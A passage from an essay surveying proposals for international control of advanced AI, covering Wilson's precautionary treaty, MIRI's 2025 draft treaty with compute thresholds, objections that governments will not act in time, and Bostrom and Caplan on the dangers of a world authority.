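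He also foresaw the opposite problem. He wrote that somebody might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, or that Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. A fixed number therefore cannot work for long, and whoever has the authority to change it holds much of the power in the system.

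### Wilson's expert body

Around 2012, Grant Wilson, a lawyer with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a treaty that would give that authority to experts. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposes one convention for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with room to add later technologies. Every state would have to join, because research moves to wherever it is legal. His example was Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned the work.

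Wilson based the treaty on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may or must act against a serious danger before the science is certain. He compared several versions. In the UN climate convention, the principle is only that uncertainty is a poor reason to delay. World Trade Organization rules let a state restrict imports when evidence is insufficient, so protection varies from country to country. Wilson chose a stronger version, in which uncertainty about a grave risk creates a duty to act.

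The duty would arise in steps:

1. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society examines a technology.
2. If the available data give "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk exceeds an acceptable level, the body decides what states must do, which could include a ban.
3. All member states apply those measures.
4. People who want to continue developing the technology have to rebut the concern.

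For some technologies, no amount of research would reveal the probability of disaster. Wilson suggested that, if the cost was modest, the experts could then require precautions against the worst case, such as an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. But a superintelligent machine might be able to defeat the failsafe, which shows the limits of his approach. He also considered banning a technology until evidence showed that people could reduce the risk. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally and open their records to inspectors, and governments would pay for serious damage caused by poor supervision. An international court could hear complaints from citizens and issue penalties and injunctions.

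States could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote, and a similar vote could add new obligations that bound every member. Wilson took this procedure from the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote. A state could therefore have to obey a rule it had voted against, which was more than Hibbard asked for. Wilson also gave the agency a clearer procedure than Hughes did. But he provided for fines and court orders where Hughes had proposed military force, and these penalties might not stop a government that expected to use its new machine to win a war.

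### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky had rejected regulation in 2001. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The team thinks researchers are not on course to learn how to make an AI pursue the aims people intend, known as the alignment problem, before someone builds a superintelligence.

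The United States and China would have to join first. The team estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The team expected most other states to follow, some because they understood the danger and others in exchange for security or access to AI infrastructure. Reluctant states would face sanctions. The plan cannot work without American consent, but in September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

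The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and international monitors watch the run. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Some models that already existed in 2025 exceeded the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft lets people keep using existing models, but it requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

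A limit on training would soon become ineffective if research continued. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take fewer than 10^22 a little over four years from now, and nobody would need permission to build it. The team therefore also proposed restricting research that makes general AI more capable or easier to train, and research that would help developers escape monitoring. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialized uses would remain legal. The research restrictions would be more intrusive than the limits on chips, since governments would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the work.

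An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says a technical body under the council would inspect chips, monitor training and update the definitions. In an emergency, the body's director could change an important threshold for up to thirty days, after which the council would have to agree to the change. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run on site.

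An earlier version, *Article III*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let the council adopt some changes by majority vote if its members failed to agree within 24 hours. The later consensus rule should be easier for the United States and China to accept, since neither could be outvoted, but it also prevents the council from condemning either country over that country's objection.

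The draft deals with that problem by leaving the use of force to individual states. If a state had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could impose sanctions or, in an emergency or after other measures had failed, launch a limited cyber or military attack on the facility. The council would review, before or after the attack, whether it was necessary and proportionate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

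Between the United States and China, the arrangement resembles Deudney's mutual restraint, because each keeps its own forces and intelligence services and can act if the other cheats. Other states would have much less protection. They would have to follow limits that those two governments set, at least until the council admitted more members. A state that refused to join would lose access to advanced AI chips and could be attacked for breaking limits it had never accepted. The team justified this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They also admitted that the treaty would deprive the world of useful technology, give up the American lead and create openings for authoritarian abuse, although they expected a greater risk of abuse on the present course.

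The plans ask for different concessions:

| Plan | Who must join | What it would forbid | Who decides | What states give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, strict version | One country, then its treaty partners | Fast learning machines outside a government project; their military use | National governments, with an international inspection body | Military use of the fastest learning machines |
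| Hughes | All states | Dangerous uses of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI | Transnational agencies | Secrecy in laboratories and freedom from outside force |
| Wilson | All states | Whatever the experts find too risky | An expert body, unless enough states overrule it | The right to refuse a rule that other members support |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then all others | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | The two leading states, by consensus | Control over large groups of chips and some AI research |

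### The alternatives MIRI rejects

MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of a paper first published in May 2025 compares this course with three others. MIRI calls its preferred course an "off switch" followed by a halt. States would first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, including ways to monitor chips. They could do this before agreeing on whether to halt. A disaster might then persuade them to halt, or they might decide to do so before one happened.

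Under the second course, the United States would race to build superintelligence first and use it to control AI development elsewhere. This is close to the singleton by conquest that Bostrom had considered. MIRI objected that rivals might attack to prevent this, and that even if the United States won the race, the machines would end up with the power. The third course was to continue the light regulation that MIRI saw in April 2026, with companies making most decisions. MIRI thought this course did nothing to prevent a loss of control and left dangerous models open to misuse, though it might carry a slightly lower risk of war.

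Under the fourth course, states would deter each other without a common authority by threatening to sabotage any AI project that went too far, through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, by destroying data centers. Each government would need to detect a rival's progress in time to act. Sabotage could start a war, and companies might also build dangerous systems to make money. MIRI noted that agreements on monitoring could make the threats more reliable, which would make this course more like a treaty.

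MIRI's ranking depends heavily on its belief that superintelligence built soon with present methods would probably cause human extinction. A government that thought the risk was very small could reasonably prefer light regulation, and one that trusted its own researchers might prefer to race. The comparison is more useful for showing what each course requires than for ranking them. Three of the four courses require some government to be able to detect and stop a foreign AI project, so rejecting a treaty does not remove the need for intrusive monitoring or the possibility of force.

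### Universal rules and lighter agreements

Other supporters of international rules place more weight on wide membership. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026) that the world has governed other global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

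Robinson had already called for binding, globally agreed regulations. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she objected to leaving safety to voluntary agreements between corporations and a few nations, in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders. A later Elders declaration, which she signed with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, gave the United Nations an essential role. The signatories rejected the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety.

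The precedents support different amounts of authority. The nuclear treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons treaty applies the same ban to every member and lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another. The World Health Organization depends on governments to report outbreaks of infectious disease and cannot compel them to. Robinson's emphasis on inclusive rules fits the chemical treaty best. MIRI's draft also applies the same limits to everyone, but like the nuclear treaty it gives the strongest states a special position.

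The Strategic Foresight Group, a research organization, proposed a lighter agreement in July 2026. States would adopt minimum safeguards, common definitions of extreme AI risks, and ways to respond together. Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, called this "a rather light form of regulation" and said that even strategic rivals might cooperate if they feared the same thing. He pointed out that states with very different outlooks had recently agreed on treaties about cybercrime and the oceans. Governments could join without giving up much sovereignty, but the compact's success would depend on whether they continued to see the danger the same way. A government that came to believe it could safely build superintelligence before its rivals would have a strong reason to leave.

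## The objection that governments will not act, or not before a crisis

Every plan in the last section needs governments to adopt it. Many writers of the period thought that governments would refuse, act too late or do more harm than good. Their complaint combined four claims:

- Legislators would write rules that do not work.
- Treaty talks would move more slowly than the technology.
- A single holdout would defeat any ban.
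- Governments and the public would move only after a disaster.

A person can accept one of these objections and reject the rest, and they need different answers. For example, faster diplomacy would not improve a badly written rule, and better drafting would not bind a state that never signed.

### Rules that nobody could write

Yudkowsky made the fullest early case against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that can plan in the real world and whose actions help people without harming them. He reviewed three policies, giving minus signs to regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign to "selective support", which means choosing the technology one prefers and speeding up its development.

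Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable" because legislators would mandate the wrong things. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory design feature called for something "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought people liked such proposals because absolute language is reassuring and because they imagined AI as a human-like captive that wants to dominate. His own design needed an AI that could rewrite itself and that would treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what is right, correcting them later if necessary. He feared that legislators who wanted to restrict the AI would see both features as loopholes.

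Yudkowsky also thought that inspectors could not check what mattered in an AI project. The Foresight Institute's guidelines advised nanotechnologists to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, which an inspector can verify fairly easily. With more effort, an inspector could confirm that an AI project used a particular architecture. But nobody could confirm that the programmers had avoided rationalizing when they explained their moral views to the machine. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring this to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into clean, separate parts. Programmers who do not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He did not believe that any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI if developers obeyed it and allow a court to verify that they had. He preferred informal pressure from people free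 to judge how well a project was doing.

He acknowledged that a review board could do some good without understanding the subject better than the best researchers, if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But he worried about the damage it would do by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

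That preference fits badly with his view that growing computing power would let less skilled teams build an AI. The leading project might then be rich or lucky but not especially wise, which is when a review board would be most useful.

Yudkowsky's objections also apply mainly to laws about how to build a safe AI, and have less force against laws that forbid building advanced AI. An inspector who enforces a limit on training runs has to count chips and operations, but doesn't have to judge whether the design is good. Yudkowsky argued separately that somebody would ignore a ban.

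### The exchange with Hibbard

On May 9, 2003, Hibbard posted his critique of the Singularity Institute to two mailing lists. Yudkowsky answered shortly after midnight, quoting it passage by passage.

Hibbard began by arguing that the institute was relying on the brightest researchers to handle the problem, and that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". Yudkowsky replied that history shows the same danger in trusting the intentions and competence of governments.

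Hibbard then argued that powerful people would try to steer the new machines to protect their own positions, and that the public could stop them only through democratic politics. Yudkowsky answered, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. People without that knowledge could not get the AI they wanted, because it "would not hear what they thought they had said", so he concluded that a struggle over whose values to install would be over "who gets to commit suicide".

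This reply assumes that anyone skilled enough to control an AI would choose to be fair. Yudkowsky defended the assumption by saying he found it hard to believe that a person could master such an art and use it for something "so small and mean". But many people have been both highly skilled and selfish, and Hibbard was concerned about the corporations and governments that employ skilled people. He predicted that these organizations would buy or seize the researchers' breakthroughs, as he said governments had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale, but this addressed only one researcher out of many.

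Hibbard also wanted a government agency to monitor AI development, and compared its rules to those for cars and household chemicals. Yudkowsky could imagine rules simple enough for people who did not understand intelligence to follow safely, but he could not write them. He thought any guidelines he could produce would protect a project only if its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, so that wealthy organizations could define them as they liked. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete, but denied that the guidelines were meant to compel anyone. He saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on a developer who opposed it.

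He traced the whole disagreement to six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making:

1. AI systems are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory.
3. No AI rapidly improves itself, so no "first" AI matters more than the rest.
4. Giving an AI a chosen morality is easy.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
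6. Officials can identify the design choices on which developers and society want different things, and these conflicts matter more than how competent the developers are.

Yudkowsky rejected all six, but conceded that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if an AI could not rapidly improve itself and officials could understand the choices at stake. His objection to regulation thus depended on his forecast about the technology. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who joined the discussion, also suggested that the speed of the change was a key point.

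Hibbard and Yudkowsky each anticipated only part of what AI is like in 2026. Hibbard was closer on who would build it, since a few very rich companies with enormous computers make the leading systems. Yudkowsky was closer on the fourth and fifth assumptions, because even the developers cannot reliably tell from a model's design what it will do.

Hibbard supplied the draft regulation that the institute had requested. He later wrote that the debate had shown the institute's "contempt for the democratic process", and he compared its members to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

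### One holdout is enough

Bill Joy had written that "we" should relinquish dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected that "we" implied a unity humanity does not have. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily decide to end world hunger.

He argued that a ban on human cloning can succeed by keeping the practice rare, because a few secret cases do not change society, whereas a ban on AI must prevent anyone from ever building it. He thought that, at best, the United States and most other nations might adopt such a ban while computing power kept growing. AI would then come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of a lone hacker, until somebody might create it by accident. He would not believe in a worldwide retreat from computing until he saw one from nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

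A failed ban could also be worse than none. Like Kurzweil, Yudkowsky expected it to drive the work underground and leave the lead to less careful people. He added that it would stop researchers from sharing work on safety and slow AI research more than it slowed the growth of computing power. Whoever eventually built an AI would then have more powerful machines and could use cruder methods.

He illustrated the mistake with a choice between two plans. The first has a 5 percent chance of eliminating a catastrophic risk and a 95 percent chance of leaving a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. The second accepts a 20 percent risk. The first plan's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent, more than four times that of the second. People who find every such risk equally unacceptable may still prefer the first plan because it includes a chance of complete safety. However, he invented these numbers.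 If a ban had a 90 percent chance of success, the same method would favor it, because its overall risk would be 9 percent, compared with 20 percent for the second plan.

In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He considered strategies that need everyone unworkable, because one defector or small group can ruin them. Others need a majority, such as most voters in a country or most members of the United Nations. He thought these sometimes succeed, but only after decades of campaigning and with a good deal of luck, and that history books mostly cover the movements that won. The rest need only one group with enough will, talent and money to complete a particular task. He usually favored these, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing politics worldwide.

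Yudkowsky then asked which kind of strategy AI would allow. A majority strategy could work if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and many friendly systems could protect people from a few hostile ones. He planned mainly for the harder case, in which the first AI has to be friendly.

A treaty is hard to place in this scheme. A majority of states can create one, but if a single holdout can build a fatal machine, the treaty works only if every state obeys. The number of possible holdouts depends on what the machine requires. As long as a leading AI needs thousands of specialized chips, a coalition that controls the supply can restrain states that never signed. If the requirements fall far enough, the coalition can no longer restrain them, and Yudkowsky's argument against bans becomes strong again.

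### Funding safe AI instead of restricting it

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, used the holdout problem in *Accelerating AI* to argue for public spending. He thought that giving up AI in the United States alone would only increase the incentive for hostile states to develop it. He also thought that a global agreement would face the same obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, as Iran and North Korea had recently shown.

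He expected verification to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, which require few technologies and a large industrial base. Many routes might lead to AI, and he thought AI research "can be done in a garage" and that colleges were already doing it. He therefore called verifying a global treaty a "nonstarter", even if it covered only weapons, and doubted that a government could enforce a ban among its own residents.

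McGinnis also rejected Joy's idea that scientists might take an oath, like the Hippocratic oath, not to do dangerous AI research. He argued that many scientists would refuse because they would not share Joy's fears. Governments would stop others from keeping the oath because computing matters so much to defense, and industry would pay scientists to break it. Even a sincere scientist would struggle to comply, since nobody can predict which discoveries will eventually lead to dangerous AI.

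McGinnis thought the government knew too little to regulate AI well. It could not list what a friendly AI project had to do, or define success clearly enough to offer a prize. But it could give grants, as the US National Institutes of Health do for medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it produced results. If friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, it could help people find ways to contain more dangerous AI. He also hoped AI would act as a "fire alarm" for other technologies, whose dangers governments are slow to notice.

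This policy differed from the Singularity Institute's, which McGinnis read as wanting the government to stay out of AI. He wanted public money to give friendly AI enough momentum to win. He agreed that hostile AI was possible, but thought AI was more likely to be indifferent to human welfare than malicious, and that programmers could fix indifference more easily. *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a later, undated article in Law & Liberty, made a similar argument and also proposed that the United States give green cards, after security vetting, to foreigners with a doctorate in computer science or a place in a doctoral program in the field.

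Grants have a clear advantage over treaties, because one country can start giving them without anyone's permission. But they do not stop careless competitors, so McGinnis's plan protects people only if the projects it funds stay ahead of those competitors. He was comfortable with that because he trusted the United States more than other countries to use AI well, including on the battlefield. A Chinese or Russian official who read the same essay would have a good reason to speed up their own country's AI development. Governments can also combine safety grants with restrictions, so the case for grants is a case against restrictions only if restrictions do harm.

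### Talks that move more slowly than the technology

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought governments were unlikely to ban AGI research either before or after an "AGI Sputnik". By this they meant a technical achievement that would make useful human-level AI look realistic in the short or medium term to the public and policy makers. The term refers to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik, which convinced many Americans at once that they were in a space race.

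Goertzel and Pitt argued that before a crisis, AI would be too useful to restrict and too hard to define. The US military would not give up its planning and scheduling software, and Wall Street would not give up its trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs. They mocked the idea of a legal limit on the intelligence of video game characters. These are all narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, but Goertzel and Pitt saw no test that could distinguish an advanced narrow system from an early step toward AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion.

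Goertzel and Pitt expected that after an AGI Sputnik, some countries would ban the technology and others would hurry ahead. AGI would advance while diplomats negotiated, and the countries that kept developing it would gain a growing advantage over the rest. Agreements on nuclear weapons and pollution had been hard to reach, even though other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away. Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception. Governments might have time to build something like the system of nuclear treaties if the achievement proved misleading because severe technical obstacles still lay between it and human-level AI.

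The argument depends on whether governments need longer to negotiate than the technology needs to go from obviously possible to dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that the technology would become dangerous quickly. They had some interest in the outcome, since they were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog and recommended developing AGI "sooner not later", but that does not make their reasoning wrong. However, they left out the chance that governments could slow the technology down. A temporary limit on the largest projects might hold for a few years, even if it could not hold forever, and give negotiators more time.

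By September 2026, heads of government were arguing about the control of AI at the United Nations, so the "Sputnik" moment that Goertzel and Pitt described has probably come, though the warning has been less sudden than that word suggests. Their prediction about diplomacy has been more accurate, since no treaty restricts the development of AGI.

Definitions have become less of a problem in one respect. Officials can apply compute thresholds without first agreeing on what intelligence is, although the thresholds catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

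### How the field weighed regulation by 2014

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey published online in December 2014, collected the existing proposals and judged each group of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted most of the objections to regulation. They thought rules for AGI were unlikely in the near future because most academics did not see it as a serious threat. Governments might regulate uses such as automated high-speed trading, but that would probably not lead to limits on basic research. They also expected lobbyists to influence any law. Developers who thought the danger exaggerated might follow the letter of the rules but ignore their purpose, so a campaign for regulation would have to persuade the profession as well as governments.

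The survey also records disagreement about how states would behave under pressure. Carl Shulman thought AGI might be so destabilizing that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. He also suggested that AI systems could serve as inspectors, able to see everything in a secret laboratory but allowed to report only treaty violations. James Miller feared that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to prevent a rival from finishing first. He thought secret development would be so easy that most nations would cheat on a treaty, even though all would be better off if none did.

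Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that secrecy would be so easy. They noted that advanced research tends to require large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect, although several writers, including McGinnis, had said that AGI needed much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons. Later developments have supported Sotala and Yampolskiy, and McGinnis's garage scenario now looks like the weakest part of his case.

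They were "generally supportive of regulation", though unsure what form would work best, and listed it among the most promising approaches for the medium term. They noted that many technologies had come under international rules, and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Sotala worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, so by 2014 a researcher there favored a policy that Yudkowsky had judged harmful on balance. The survey reflects the views of a small group of specialists, and its authors offered their judgment as a starting point for debate.

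### Who said that governments wait for a disaster?

The claim that states will control AI only after a crisis is harder to trace than the other three. Yudkowsky did not make it in *Creating Friendly AI* or in his 2003 reply to Hibbard. In 2001, he had a worry closer to the opposite, that a "technophobic panic" would make governments more likely to act, and to act badly, and that public misinformation might peak "at the worst possible time".

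Goertzel and Pitt described an AGI Sputnik as an achievement rather than a crisis, and they doubted that governments would ban AGI even after it. Sotala and Yampolskiy changed the emphasis in their summary. They wrote that governments might not enact regulation until after an AGI Sputnik, which makes the event sound like what would prompt them to act.

Other writers made narrower claims. Gubrud observed in 1997 that support for arms control comes from public fear of war, which is scarce in peacetime. In 2005 Bostrom suggested that support for a singleton might grow either gradually or because of a catastrophe. Neither wrote that states act only after a disaster, and it is unclear who first made that claim about AI.

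Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the best early explanation of why governments might not act, or not before a crisis. It defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them. They have never lived through an existential disaster, so Bostrom suspected that they fear it much less than they should. He added that markets tend to undersupply protection against such risks, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. He also did not think a correct forecast would be enough, since people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

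### If the first disaster is the last

Bostrom still held that governments would have to foresee new kinds of threat and accept the burdens of prevention in advance. He called the usual method of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable" for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn. He did not accept national sovereignty as an excuse for failing to act. Hughes similarly defended his supranational agencies against the charge of impracticality by arguing that there was no other choice.

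Both men were right that waiting is a poor plan, but that does not show that governments will act sooner. If people respond only to disasters they have experienced, and the first AI disaster kills everyone, they will never respond. That would be a reason for pessimism about every plan that needs governments.

Governments might still act in time if an AI first caused a serious accident that people survived, because a frightened public might then demand controls. Whether such an accident would come early enough depends on how quickly AI systems become more powerful. In a hard takeoff, a system might go from being too weak to do much harm to being too strong to stop, with little time in between. If progress takes years, such accidents become much more likely.

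The more serious AI accidents governments wait for before acting, the less likely the world is to survive until they do. Suppose the world would not survive one in ten such accidents. If governments act after the first, the chance of surviving until then is 90 percent. If they act only after three, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and if they act only after ten, it is about 35 percent. These figures assume the risk stays the same each time, but later accidents would probably involve more capable machines, so the real odds would fall faster.

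People would also have to draw the right lesson from a crisis. If terrorists used an AI to make a weapon, governments might restrict who can use such systems but not their development. After an accident in a military program, each side might decide that it needed better AI than the other. Panicked legislators might choose the "unbreakable" rules that Yudkowsky feared. A crisis makes people willing to act but gives them little time to think, so a government would do better if it already had a workable treaty, inspectors and a way to locate large computers. The claim that most states will not adopt the rules before a crisis therefore supports preparing early.

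### The odds of a private project

Yudkowsky's alternative to regulation was for a capable group to build a Friendly AI first. He still held this view a decade later. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

But the failure of governments would not make such a project likely to succeed. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky himself wrote that Friendly AI needs an extraordinary effort on several levels, that testing is not enough to show that an AI has taken on the intended values, and that "a single misstep could be fatal". The group would have to solve this problem, finish before less careful rivals, and produce an AI able to prevent later disasters. If each of these steps had an independent 50% chance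 of success, the plan would succeed one time in eight.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had been more optimistic about how much work safety would take. He predicted that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of the system, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. He expected differences in money and talent to matter more. If safety takes much longer than that, the careful team loses the race, and the plan fails for the same reason that voluntary restraint fails.

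Yudkowsky proposed that the first AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on it. In his 2005 *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard imagined that the Singularity Institute considered this and decided not to create superintelligent minds. He asked how that would stop anyone else from creating them by other methods, especially if the institute ignored politics. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued more generally that safe AI from some developers is not enough, and that any solution must also make nearly all the others safe or keep them from doing great harm. A private group can meet that condition only if its machine becomes powerful enough to police the rest, and the group would then have created a singleton without asking anyone.

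Hibbard also conceded in his critique that people who campaigned to prevent AI altogether would very likely lose, because voters would gain so much from increasingly intelligent systems. This concession helps his opponents, though it was also one reason he wanted to regulate AI rather than ban it. The same difficulty faces today's proposals to halt development, which would require voters to give up benefits they can already see.

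The small-group strategy is also weak because any number of groups can decide that governments will fail and that their own group is capable. Each new project adds competition and risk, so the strategy, which needs only one group, works best if most other groups reject it.

### The objection in 2025 and 2026

The most powerful opponents of global AI control are now in the US government. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. In his September 2026 speech at the United Nations, described earlier, President Trump rejected global control.

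Vance and Trump were announcing one country's policy, which could change, whereas Yudkowsky, McGinnis, Goertzel and Pitt were predicting how states in general would act. The refusal by Vance and Trump is still strong evidence that agreement is not possible for now, since no workable limit could leave out the country with the leading AI companies. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after an election or a serious accident, and it does not show that an agreement would fail if the United States supported one.

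Yudkowsky once argued against regulation but now favors an international halt, which he and Soares argued for in their 2025 book. His institute, MIRI, once planned to build the first Friendly AI and now proposes a halt too. His early argument was that government action looked worse than a small, skilled team that might solve the problem in time. MIRI's researchers no longer expect anyone to solve it in time with present methods, so a treaty can now look better to them than such a project, even though it is unlikely to be adopted.

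MIRI's plans also answer some of the old objections. They start with the United States and China, so not every state has to agree at the outset, and they rely on counting chips, so officials do not have to recognize a safe design. They call for building the "off switch" before deciding on a halt, which allows for the possibility that only a disaster will persuade governments to act.

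## The objection that a world authority would be a danger in itself

A world authority strong enough to stop every state from building dangerous AI would probably also be strong enough to stop anyone from removing it from power. Some critics therefore worried more about governments unifying than about the effort failing.

### What a bad singleton would lack

Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races, but he warned in 2005 that with one, "all the eggs are in one basket." States turn bad too, he wrote, but if a singleton turns bad, so does the whole civilization.

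The existence of other states limits the damage that one bad government can do. If it ruins its economy, other states may overtake it. Neighbors may invade or intervene, and some of its people can leave. Inventions from abroad eventually reach it, and the example of a more successful country can inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom added that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge, in which case it could last forever.

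He also expected some singletons to waste a great deal on extra layers of bureaucracy. A nation that tried to create a singleton by force while others still had significant power would risk war, though he noted that trying to prevent a singleton could be dangerous too.

Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to make up for its lack of rivals. But a region would be a refuge only as long as the central authority could not close it. Regions that kept their own forces, as the members of Deudney's union would, could protect themselves better, but they could also use those forces to defy the ban on dangerous AI.

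### Caplan on succession and outside competition

The economist Bryan Caplan, of George Mason University, tried to estimate the danger. Econlib published an early version of his argument in 2005, and the full version became a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Totalitarian governments try to remake people through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media and the economy. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked whether that was luck. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao held power very securely until they died, even when millions starved. Their systems softened afterward because new leaders, such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping, were unwilling to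 keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

Caplan thought the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but then it stops borrowing ideas and falls behind its rivals, who may eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk. So a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to the outside world or become weak. A totalitarian world state would not face this choice, because its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own and it would have no rivals to fall behind if it stagnated.

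New technology might also solve the problem of succession. Caplan thought better surveillance would matter little, because the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might find these sceptics, and life extension might let the dictator rule indefinitely.

Caplan then gave his own probabilities that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more:

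| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan offered these figures as guesses, and they fit poorly with his statement in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. Even a 20 percent chance of a single country, multiplied by his 25 percent risk of totalitarianism under one, gives the full 5 percent. Either his overall figure is too low or he expected a loose world government under which separate countries survive. Ilya Somin, a law professor who built on Caplan's argument at The Volokh Conspiracy, guessed only that the chance of global totalitarianism within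 a century or two of unification is "far less than 50%", and thought even a small risk should give people pause.

Caplan's 25 percent can still illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose unification adds 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny, and such tyranny is as bad as extinction. Unification is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 25 points. People who think an AI race will probably kill everyone could accept that trade, but someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could not. Caplan agreed that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But he concluded from history that most alarms are exaggerated, and he thought endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

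A totalitarian world state might also be bad at the job it was created to do. Caplan observed that people under such governments are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But once a totalitarian government takes a danger seriously, it can act forcefully, as Stalin did when he built nuclear weapons.

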